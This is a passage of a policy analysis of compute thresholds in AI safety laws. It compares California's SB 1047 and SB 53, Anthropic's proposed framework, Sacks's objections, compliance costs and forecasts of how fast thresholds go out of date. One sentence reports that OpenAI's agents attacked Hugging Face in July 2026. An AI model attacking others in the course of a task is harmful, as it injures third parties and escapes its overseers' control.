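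The group generally advised choosing the type of threshold that matches a law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could use revenue or staff numbers, while a law against misuse could use tests of dangerous capabilities. The group also considered timing, because a developer can't take precautions during training if it learns only after release that the law applies. Its other considerations were how easily people can agree on a measurement and whether outsiders can check it. On the last point, it cited an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few reported anything.

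Training compute does well on timing and fairly well on measurement, but outsiders can check it only with help from whoever runs or monitors the computers. The group also noted that training compute does not reflect how people distribute and use a model, and it listed improving algorithms, distillation and the growing use of inference compute among the measure's other weaknesses. It concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

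The report supported Newsom's complaint that computation and cost are poor measures of risk. It gave less support to leaving large models unregulated, since it also called for more transparency, incident reporting and independent assessment of AI developers. The group did not propose a different threshold or provide the measurement Newsom had said SB 1047 lacked.

Everyone who commented on compute thresholds accepted that the thresholds had significant flaws. Some still considered them necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The final version of the group's report criticised relying on compute alone more strongly than the draft had. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, preferred thresholds that combine compute with other measures to thresholds based on the developer. It warned that any threshold would eventually become obsolete, so legislators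 should make the definitions quick and easy to update.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, went through several versions. The July 2025 text covered any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*). From 2027, the Attorney General could have redefined which developers were covered. The committee then added a $100 million revenue test, to spare smaller start-ups, and yearly audits from 2030.

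By September the Legislature had raised the revenue test to $500 million, removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It had also replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) attributes these and other changes to opponents' concerns. Every round of amendments kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

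| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | 10^26, including later fine-tuning |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Developer's revenue above $500 million, for the main duties |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency, by binding regulation | The Legislature, after yearly advice |
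| Model with an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The change from a training-cost test to a revenue test altered which developers face the strictest rules. A start-up with revenue of $50 million that spent $150 million on a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have faced every duty in SB 1047, but has only the lighter duties under SB 53. A company with revenue of $10 billion that did the same run for $76 million, using faster 8-bit arithmetic, would not have been covered by SB 1047 but faces every duty in SB 53.

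### Whether the number was the obstacle

Most of Newsom's objections to the scope of SB 1047 apply to SB 53 as well. The new law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it leaves out the smaller, specialised ones he warned about. Its coverage does not depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. Its revenue test limits the main duties to even fewer developers, and its threshold is harder to update than the one he rejected. If these objections had been decisive in 2024, they should have counted against SB 53 too.

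The duties changed far more than the threshold did. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their plans, follow them and report incidents. Anthropic supported the bill and, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, praised it for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year’s efforts". At least for Anthropic, the problem with SB 1047 had been the duties it imposed on developers of covered models, not the bill's criteria for which models were covered.

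This makes it likely that the number was not the main obstacle, but it does not prove what changed Newsom's mind. In the year between the bills, his working group reported and the first model passed 10^26 operations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of the working group's report, so Newsom had a reason to sign it that he did not have in 2024. His two decisions are also consistent if he thought compute was too crude a basis for shutdown duties and lawsuits but good enough for disclosure. In that case, the threshold did matter in 2024, because SB 1047 tied those duties and lawsuits to it.

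Lighter duties reduce the burden of covering a harmless model, but they do nothing about the dangerous models a threshold misses. The California Legislature at least acknowledges this gap in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which partly addresses the concern about false security.

Business groups used the same gap to argue against SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. They quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on ordinary company measures such as staff numbers. DeepSeek is a poor example of what the revenue test misses, because its R1 model fell below the compute threshold anyway. The revenue test makes a difference only for companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations but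 earn $500 million or less. The working group also worried that a law based on company size would catch large firms that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this problem because it covers only companies that exceed the compute threshold.

The groups were right that revenue is a poor indicator of a model's danger. But their argument, like Newsom's in 2024, supports a wider law, and in the same letter they asked for lower penalties and at least 60 days to correct violations.

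The working group advised that governments should be able to change both the numbers and the kind of measure they use. The yearly review under SB 53 follows only part of this advice. The Department of Technology can recommend a different kind of test, including one based on a model's capabilities, but cannot adopt it. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute figures but not replace compute with another measure.

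## Large models that pose little danger and who bears the cost

A compute threshold is what lawyers call over-inclusive when it covers models that pose little danger. This matters more when the threshold triggers heavier duties. Developers have to write reports and pay auditors, and the public loses out if useful models arrive late or not at all. How serious the problem is depends on how many such models exist above 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and on whether their developers can easily afford to comply.

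### Harmless models above the thresholds

For the purposes of these laws, a harmless model is one that could not seriously help anyone cause a catastrophe, even with its safeguards removed. A model that has not yet caused a catastrophe does not necessarily qualify. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), observed that the leading companies' recent incident reports describe no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Judged only by such damage, every model so far has been harmless, including the ones that can turn browser crashes into working attacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, cites the case of Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. The attack stayed below both limits, but he thinks any reasonable person would want the law to require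 a report of it.

Some large models are relatively weak. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European compute threshold, but five months after its release DeepSeek reported that V3, trained with less than a tenth of the compute, did better on most tests. The threshold therefore excludes the stronger of the two models. This does not prove that Llama is harmless, but anyone who isn't worried about V3 has little reason to worry about Llama.

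Grok 3 is the best candidate for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations that poses little danger. It was a frontier model in February 2025 and has probably fallen well behind since then, though a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous.

Narrow scientific models are a weaker example. The biology models ESM3 and Evo 2 are below every general threshold and too narrow for the legal definitions. Text-to-video models are a more plausible example in Europe, where the guidelines treat them as general-purpose. If a studio used 2 × 10^25 operations to train one, the law would presume that it posed a systemic risk, even if it could not explain how to grow a virus. Such a model would probably be too narrow for the American state laws at any size.

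The most ordinary example of a large model that poses little danger is a near-copy of one the developer has already tested. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and later uses another 10^24 to make its answers shorter. California law adds the two amounts, so the updated model is a frontier model, as the original was. The developer can reuse most of its earlier tests but must publish a new transparency report if the change is substantial.

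Most of the real examples are therefore general models that are old or used their compute inefficiently, and they belong to companies as rich as Meta. That weakens the complaint about cost for now, but the complaint would become stronger if smaller companies began to train models of this size.

### Whom Anthropic's framework would cover

That possibility was at the centre of a dispute over federal law in 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A company would be covered if it met this condition:

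(C > 10^25) and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

Here C is the training compute of the company's models, R is its annual revenue from AI, and S is its annual spending on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation. The framework combines Europe's compute threshold with a test of company size that Europe does not have.

The size test largely determines which developers the framework covers. A start-up that spends $10 million on a training run and earns $50 million a year would have no obligations under the framework, whereas California would require basic reports from any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the criteria would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

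Those companies would have heavier duties than any American state imposes. They would have to test their models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could make those risks worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, certify every year that they had followed their own safety framework, and bring in an independent evaluator. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, and sets out several ways to do so.

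The framework would also exempt near-copies of earlier models from needing a system card, which documents a model's tests and abilities. A developer would have to publish a card only if a new model was materially more capable in one of the risk categories, or had materially weaker safeguards, than a comparable earlier model. A cheaper version with the same abilities and safeguards would not need one. The exemption's weakness is that the developer would usually be the first to judge what counts as "materially".

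### Sacks's attack on the 10^25 line

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next day in a post, partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St. took this to mean start-ups far below that scale. That reading cannot be right if that scale is 10^25 operations, because a threshold does not cover models below it.

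If the bill used only the compute threshold, Sacks would have a strong case. Many venture-funded start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, which cost $7 million to $14 million in 2024 and would cost perhaps half that by late 2026.

His charge depends on whether the draft kept the size test. Published accounts suggest that it did, but they don't prove it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represented the framework's proposals. Alex Bores, a critic of the draft whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also thought that it closely matched the framework. However, Baker Botts describes the $500 million and $1 billion conditions as part of the June framework and does not say that the bill repeats them.

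With the size test in place, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. Cesar Fernandez, who heads Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up with $500 million in annual revenue. But WIRED wrote that a handful of promising start-ups could arguably reach that revenue, because competitive frontier models now take billions of dollars in capital.

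As AI spreads through the industry, more companies could still eventually meet both the revenue and compute conditions without coming any nearer to the frontier. A software company that earns $600 million a year from AI products and trains its own modest model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would be covered even if the leading models used a hundred times as many. The framework also does not specify how to count a model that a company fine-tunes from someone else's, which matters when the original took close to 10^25 operations.

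Regular updates could prevent this, and under Anthropic's framework a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The draft bill seems to have been weaker. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, described the power to make rules as "almost nonexistent" in the draft and very strong in a competing House bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complained that only Congress could strengthen the rules once the bill had displaced state laws. A lack of rulemaking power could also harm smaller companies, since the agency could not raise an outdated threshold.

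In Anthropic's public reply, Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, listed four main criticisms, none of which was about the compute threshold. They concerned the override of state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that triggers that power, and whether the draft took account of the summer's incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Most of its critics that week thought the bill too weak, so the complaint about start-ups was a minority view.

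### A hundredfold gap

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his claim that the threshold was about 100 times below leading models, which would put those models at around 10^27 operations. It cites no independent estimate.

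The figure is plausible. If the largest models had just passed 10^26 in February 2025 and then grown four- to fivefold a year, they would have reached between 1.1 × 10^27 and 1.7 × 10^27 by November 2026. But this extrapolation assumes a steady trend, which GPT-5 probably broke.

Suppose Sacks is right about the gap. According to figures from Mertens and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 4.9. If a leading model scored 90% on their general test, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would score about 65%, assuming it came from the same period and an equally efficient developer. So Sacks can fairly call the smaller model less capable.

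The smaller model may still be dangerous. In asking about the frontier, he assumes that a safety law should cover only the most advanced models. Anthropic wants to cover models that could be dangerous, and it expects the compute needed to train one may fall. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trained with about 10^25 operations, had cyber skills close to those of a model that was leading less than a year earlier. Whether a threshold of 10^25 is too low depends on how dangerous such a model is, which its distance from the frontier does not show.

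### What the duties cost

Sacks also argues, according to EconoTimes, that richer companies can absorb the expense more easily, which would give them an advantage over smaller firms and independent developers. The EconoTimes account gives no dollar figure, and Anthropic's framework lists duties without estimating their cost. Sacks and Anthropic also have an interest in the outcome, because Sacks, as a venture capitalist, gains if start-ups face fewer rules, and Anthropic gains if its rivals face more.

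In its statement supporting California's SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, complying would cost those companies little extra, but it would cost more for a newcomer that has to build its testing and reporting from nothing. Anthropic also praised the bill for exempting smaller companies.

Sacks's argument about fixed costs is sound in principle, because writing a safety framework or testing a model for help with biological weapons takes about as much work at a company with $600 million in revenue as at one with $60 billion. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* defends Anthropic's sincerity but grants that regulation often ends up helping established companies. Anthropic could be sincere and still gain from rules that its smaller competitors struggle to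 afford to follow.

To see how large the burden would have to be to matter, suppose the full set of duties requires five specialists at $300,000 a year each, plus $1 million a year for an outside audit and legal advice. The total would be $2.5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | $2.5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 12.5% |
| $400 million | 0.6% |
| $600 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% |

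The burden on developers also depends on where the compute threshold is set. If a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations costs $140 million, the $2.5 million cost of the full duties adds less than 2%. At the same cost per operation, a run at the European threshold of 10^25 costs about $14 million, so the duties add 18%. A developer just above the American threshold can probably bear the full duties, but one just above the European threshold might struggle.

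The price of an audit depends on the rules for auditors. Bullock warned that without government licences, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Licensing would probably make audits more expensive, but even a cheap audit is a waste of money if it finds nothing.

Overlapping laws add some cost, though less than their number suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois have the same core priorities as bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and that an emerging consensus centres on published safety frameworks. One document could serve several states. Where deadlines for incident reports differ, a company can work to the shortest. A single federal law would save more effort, but if it displaced the state laws and then went out of date, companies and the public would be stuck with its flaws.

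### Two invented companies under state law

Two hypothetical American companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained one general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $167 million, and offer it in California, New York and Illinois. Each spends $400 million a year on AI research and development. They differ only in revenue, all of it from AI. Alder earns $600 million a year and Birch earns $400 million. By 2028, when the Illinois audit duty begins, their positions would be as follows.

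| | Alder ($600 million) | Birch ($400 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | The same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | No |
| Summaries of internal risk assessments | Normally every three months | None |
| Disclosure statements | Every year in Illinois, every two years in New York | None |
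| Independent audit | Every year, for Illinois | None |
| Largest civil penalty for a first violation | $1 million in each state | None |
| Assumed yearly cost | $2.5 million | $150,000 |

The last row uses the assumptions above for Alder and half of one specialist's time for Birch. The laws would cost Alder about 0.4% of its revenue and Birch about 0.04%. If Alder committed a first violation in each of the three states, its penalties would total at most $3 million, or 0.5% of its revenue. Birch must also follow the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois, which should cost it little unless it breaks them.

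State law therefore already spares a company like Birch most of the burden that Sacks described, but it also creates a jump in costs at $500 million in revenue. If a company's revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million, its assumed costs would rise by $2.35 million the following year, more than the $2 million in added revenue. A merger can also trigger the jump, because the California statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, counts the revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates". If a company with $10 billion in revenue bought Birch, Birch would move into the heavier category without any change to its model.

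Other rules would sort the two companies differently, and the clearest contrast is with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes three levels of duty. At one level, any developer above 10^26 operations owes transparency and incident reports. At another, a "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also owes a safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration. Alder and Birch each spend $1.2 billion in three years, so both would count as large.

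| Rules | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Main duties | Basic duties |
| EU AI Act, if they offer the model there | All systemic-risk duties, unless they rebut the presumption | The same |
| Anthropic's framework | All duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework, audit and registration | The same |

Both companies trained the same size of model in every row, so the differences for Birch come from the tests of company size.

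### What each remedy gives up

Revenue floors protect small companies and are easy to apply, because a company can check its own accounts. They also exempt a laboratory that has billions from investors but no revenue. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, applied a revenue floor even to the basic category of frontier developer, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that such a laboratory could then train frontier models and have no duties under the draft.

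Counting research spending, as Anthropic proposes, partly closes that gap, but a laboratory without sales that spent $900 million a year would still be exempt under the framework, however dangerous its model. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026) keeps basic duties for every developer above 10^26 and reserves its strictest duties for the roughly five companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A licensed outside body must assess whether those companies' safety practices are adequate. Because the dividing lines are still financial, a smaller company with an equally capable model would avoid that assessment.

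One direct way to spare harmless models is to let developers contest their coverage. Under the EU's procedure, Meta could argue that Llama 3.1 405B is now far less capable than the leading models. The film-clip studio could make a similar case. But the procedure does little for a safe model that is as capable as the leading ones, and the cost of gathering evidence would burden a start-up more than Meta.

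An early version of California's SB 1047 was more generous. As *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes it, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" after deciding that its model was incapable of massive harm, and then file its reasons with a new state office. That would have been quicker than waiting for a regulator's decision, but a developer that misjudged its model could have exempted a dangerous one.

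Lighter duties for smaller developers reduce the burden each time the law covers a harmless model by mistake, and no one has to identify which models are harmless. Birch's basic report takes little work, but the state learns very little about danger from it. If Birch's model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the state would receive no safety framework and no audit, and it could not fine Birch under these laws for failing to report an incident.

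Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through a system of approvals, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability needs no compute threshold, and a company whose model harms nobody owes no damages. But liability compensates people after they are harmed, and a start-up with $20 million in revenue could not pay for a catastrophe that caused $1 billion in damage.

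## How fast a fixed number goes out of date

David Sacks asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier, and the same question arises for any fixed threshold. The number goes out of date in two opposite ways. Developers use more compute each year, so more models cross the threshold, including unremarkable ones. Training methods also improve, so models below the threshold can have capabilities that once required a model above it. Raising the threshold would exclude the unremarkable models, but it would also exclude more of the capable ones.

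### More models cross the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or about fivefold a year, which matches the pace Epoch AI reports for the largest training runs since 2020 (with a 90% range of four- to sixfold). Grok 3 was the first model over the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and it used more than four times that amount.

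Growth in the largest training runs then seems to have slowed. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. In October Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27, citing a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates. That is about twice the total for Grok 3, which came out 19 months earlier. Growth of fivefold a year would have multiplied Grok 3's total by nearly 13 in that time. A company may have done a larger run that outsiders don't know about. Astra's total still supports Sacks's claim that leading models had reached about 100 times the European threshold.

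Well before Astra, the European threshold of 10^25 covered many more models than the handful Philipp Hacker counted in 2023. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 and mentions another 22 that might be. One of the 33, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, was trained with about a fortieth of Grok 3's compute.

Counts like this are rough. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10^25, so if that figure is too low by the same factor, the model is over the American threshold. The method also gets harder to use as training improves, because a new model may have used less compute than an older one with the same score. For that reason, Epoch AI did not use scores to estimate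 the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro.

### Two forecasts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many notable models would cross various thresholds by 2030. It projected the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on chips, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it has been since 2010, sampled models from that distribution, and counted those above each threshold.

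In the middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models released grows by 18% a year. Epoch AI also modeled a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction, and an aggressive one, in which a single cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

| Notable models above 10^26 operations | Conservative | Middle | Aggressive |
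|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These totals count each new training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model. A law that treats a heavily modified model as a new one would cover more models. Epoch AI tested its forecasting method by withholding recent data. Its forecasts of the number of new models in a year were off by an average of five when made two years ahead and 8.5 when made five years ahead.

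Epoch AI knew of only one other detailed forecast, released about a month earlier. It used the same database but ran only to the end of 2028. Its 90% confidence intervals for that date were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It also showed the number of new models over a fixed threshold rising each year. Epoch AI's middle scenario has 80 models above 10^26 by the start of 2028 and 235 two years later, which probably puts it in the upper half of the 45-to-148 range at the end of 2028.

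So far, the number of models above 10^26 looks lower than Epoch AI forecast. Its middle scenario had about 10 by the start of 2026, but its list for mid-2025 puts only two above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. Grok 4 and Astra bring the number to at least four. Google and OpenAI do not publish their training compute totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast of 30 by the start of 2027 is far off or whether other models have passed 10^26 but lack estimates.

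Chip supply and the length of training runs also give reason to expect slower growth. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest run kept growing 4.6-fold a year, its share of the world's AI computing would almost quadruple in four years, leaving less for other uses, such as serving customers. The earlier forecast assumed growth of about 4.1-fold a year, which is also faster than the growth in chip capacity. Lengthening runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and it expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027.

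Slower growth would postpone the problem for a few years at most. Even the conservative scenario has 61 models above 10^26 by 2030. Raising the threshold tenfold does not delay it much either. In the middle scenario, the first models above 10^27 appear only a year after the first above 10^26, and there are more than 100 of them by 2030.

### The same capability needs less compute

The second kind of drift comes from algorithmic efficiency. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, the time until a tenth of the compute is enough is:

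t = 1 / log₁₀(g)

If training efficiency triples each year, g is 3 and t is about 2.1 years. A developer could then use 10^25 operations to match a model that had needed 10^26 about two years earlier. The American state laws would impose no frontier-model duties on that developer, even though its model is just as capable.

Nobody knows g precisely. Epoch AI reports estimates from 1.8 to 5.3, and a threefold gain is near the middle of that range. Analyses that compare finished models by their test scores have found faster progress. In one, the estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Estimates of how fast followers catch up with a result that a leader has already achieved range from 16- to 60-fold.

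| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 operations can do what took 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same capability. Researchers can compare models by how well they predict text, which mostly reflects pre-training, or by how well they do on mathematics and science questions, which also improves with reinforcement learning and better data. A method that raises test scores a lot may hardly change text prediction, so using test scores gives a faster rate of progress.

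The catch-up estimates also measure matching a leader's result, which is different from reaching it first. A follower knows the result is possible, can read about some of the methods, and may train on the leader's outputs. It may also have tuned its model for the tests used in the comparison, in which case the estimate exaggerates its gain in general ability.

The estimate also depends heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek V3 came out five months after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and used less than a tenth of the compute. If its lead were due entirely to progress over time, the rate would be about 350-fold a year, which is absurd. Most of the gap must come from DeepSeek training more efficiently than Meta, since Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely even among models of the same period. An estimate that compares an inefficient earlier model with an unusually efficient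 later one will therefore be too high.

The fast estimates still matter for a safety law. A threshold begins to miss a dangerous capability when the first developer reaches that capability with less compute than the threshold, and that developer is likely to be an efficient one. The slower estimates are a better guide to when models with the capability become common below the threshold.

Grok 3 was the first model to cross the American threshold of 10^26 operations. If training efficiency triples each year, an equally capable model would need only 10^26 operations by about July 2026. Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain would put the date anywhere from early 2026 to autumn 2027. So by the time New York's act takes effect in January 2027, a company may well be able to train a model as capable as Grok 3 without crossing the threshold.

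### Who gains when training gets more efficient

Gains in efficiency help large developers as well as small ones, so they do not show that small developers are overtaking large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of such gains. Developers can reach a given performance with less investment in compute, so more of them can afford it, which the paper calls the access effect. Every developer also gets better performance for the same investment, which it calls the performance effect.

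Suppose that one developer always trains with 5 × 10^26 operations and another with 5 × 10^25, and that training efficiency triples each year. When the first developer's model acquires a new capability, the second developer's model acquires it 2.1 years later. By then the first developer's 5 × 10^26 operations achieve what would have taken 5 × 10^27 at the start, so the first developer is still ahead.

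The American threshold covers only the first developer, and covers it throughout. A fixed threshold can therefore still cover the model in which a new capability is likely to appear first, despite efficiency gains. But from about the second year on, those gains mean that the law covers one model with that capability and exempts another.

Falling prices speed up this spread. If a developer spends the same amount each year, and a dollar buys twice as many operations every 2.1 years, its compute grows about 1.4-fold a year on top of the threefold gain in efficiency. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the leader's starting point after about 1.6 years. A compute threshold would capture only the part of this progress that comes from using more operations.

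### Which way to move the number

How a legislature should update a threshold depends on which models it wants to cover. It has to raise the number as the largest training run grows if it wants to cover only the leading models, but lower it as methods improve if it wants to cover every model with at least a certain capability. The following figures start from 10^26 and assume that the largest run grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold.

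| Years after the start | To keep covering only the leaders | To keep covering the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After two years the two numbers differ by a factor of 225. If the largest run grows only 1.6-fold a year, about the pace from Grok 3 to Astra, they still differ by a factor of 23. No single amount of training compute can serve both purposes for long, and a threshold left at 10^26 serves each of them somewhat worse every year.

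Whether either kind of drift is a defect depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to address danger, a growing number of covered models is not a failure, because a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. Epoch AI likewise notes that a static threshold will govern increasingly capable models over time. If the 2025 model deserved a closer look, so will the 2030 model and 200 others like it. The regulator will then be short of staff and money, and perhaps of public patience, but it will still be looking at the right models.

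The Center for Data Innovation treats the same growth as a failure, because lawmakers meant to single out a handful of exceptional systems and are on course to cover a couple of hundred. This criticism is right if the duties are justified by how exceptional a model is. The European Act comes closest to this view, since its test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The American state laws address catastrophes, and a model can help cause one even if it is far from the most advanced.

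On that reading, Europe and the states each have the threshold that suits them less well. Europe wants to cover the leading models, but ordinary models crossed its lower threshold first. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did not reach the states' higher threshold, although their aim is to prevent catastrophes. Europe can correct for the mismatch through rebuttal and designation, which the states lack.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

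A law meant to cover the leading models could set its threshold as a share of the largest training run so far, for example a tenth. The forecast that runs to 2028 projects that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify under this rule from 2025 to 2028. Because that number doesn't rise steeply, a regulator could plan for it.

Epoch AI uses the same cut-off for models "near" the largest training run, and its scenarios suggest that the number of such models will probably stay steady, but may not. It projects 11 in 2030 in its middle scenario, three in its conservative one and 56 in its aggressive one. The number depends on how many companies can afford training runs close in size to the largest.

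The existing thresholds have fallen as a share of the largest training run. When negotiators agreed the European Act in December 2023, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so the Act's threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of the largest run. By October 2026 it was about a hundredth. The threshold of 10^26 in President Biden's order was nearly five times GPT-4's total when he signed it, and is now about a tenth of Astra's. A rule set at a tenth of the largest run would therefore currently give almost exactly the number that California, New York and Illinois use.

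The rule has serious weaknesses. A developer can predict its own training compute but not its competitors', so it could not be sure before training whether the law would apply. A regulator would not always know the largest total either, because that figure may be a trade secret and outside estimates are typically off by a factor of two. The regulator could address both problems by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing one number each January to apply for the whole year.

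A relative threshold would still exempt models merely because someone else had built a bigger one. If a company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would jump to 10^27, and every new model up to that size would be exempt, including one as capable as Astra, even though such a model would be no safer than before. A relative threshold suits a law about the leading models, such as a rule for early warning of new capabilities. But as the only trigger in a law against catastrophes, it would release models from scrutiny just as more companies became able to build them.

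### Export controls on fast computers

The United States has tried to regulate computing by a fixed number before. In the 1990s it required licences to export fast computers to certain countries and set the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measured speed, while the thresholds in AI law measure the total computation used in training, but it had a similar weakness as a proxy. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, explained that a higher figure meant greater raw speed but did not show how well a machine would perform a particular task.

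The executive branch relaxed the limits in the mid-1990s, relying heavily on a Stanford study from November 1995. One argument for relaxing them was that buyers could get such machines elsewhere, but GAO found little support for this in 1998. American manufacturers reported no lost sales to foreign competitors in the countries of most concern, and those countries apparently could not buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction.

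The limits kept rising anyway. In July 1999 the executive branch set out plans for a further increase, which GAO (1999) reviewed for the Senate. By December 2000 the limit for countries of concern was 28,000 MTOPS. In January 2002 the President announced that the limit for countries such as China, India and Russia would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The new limit was nearly seven times the December 2000 limit.

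Buyers could also get round the limit. In December 2000, GAO called the system "ineffective" because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from linking many slower ones that needed no licence. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* accordingly counted a cluster of ordinary workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. AI law has a similar gap when a developer combines several models that are each below the threshold.

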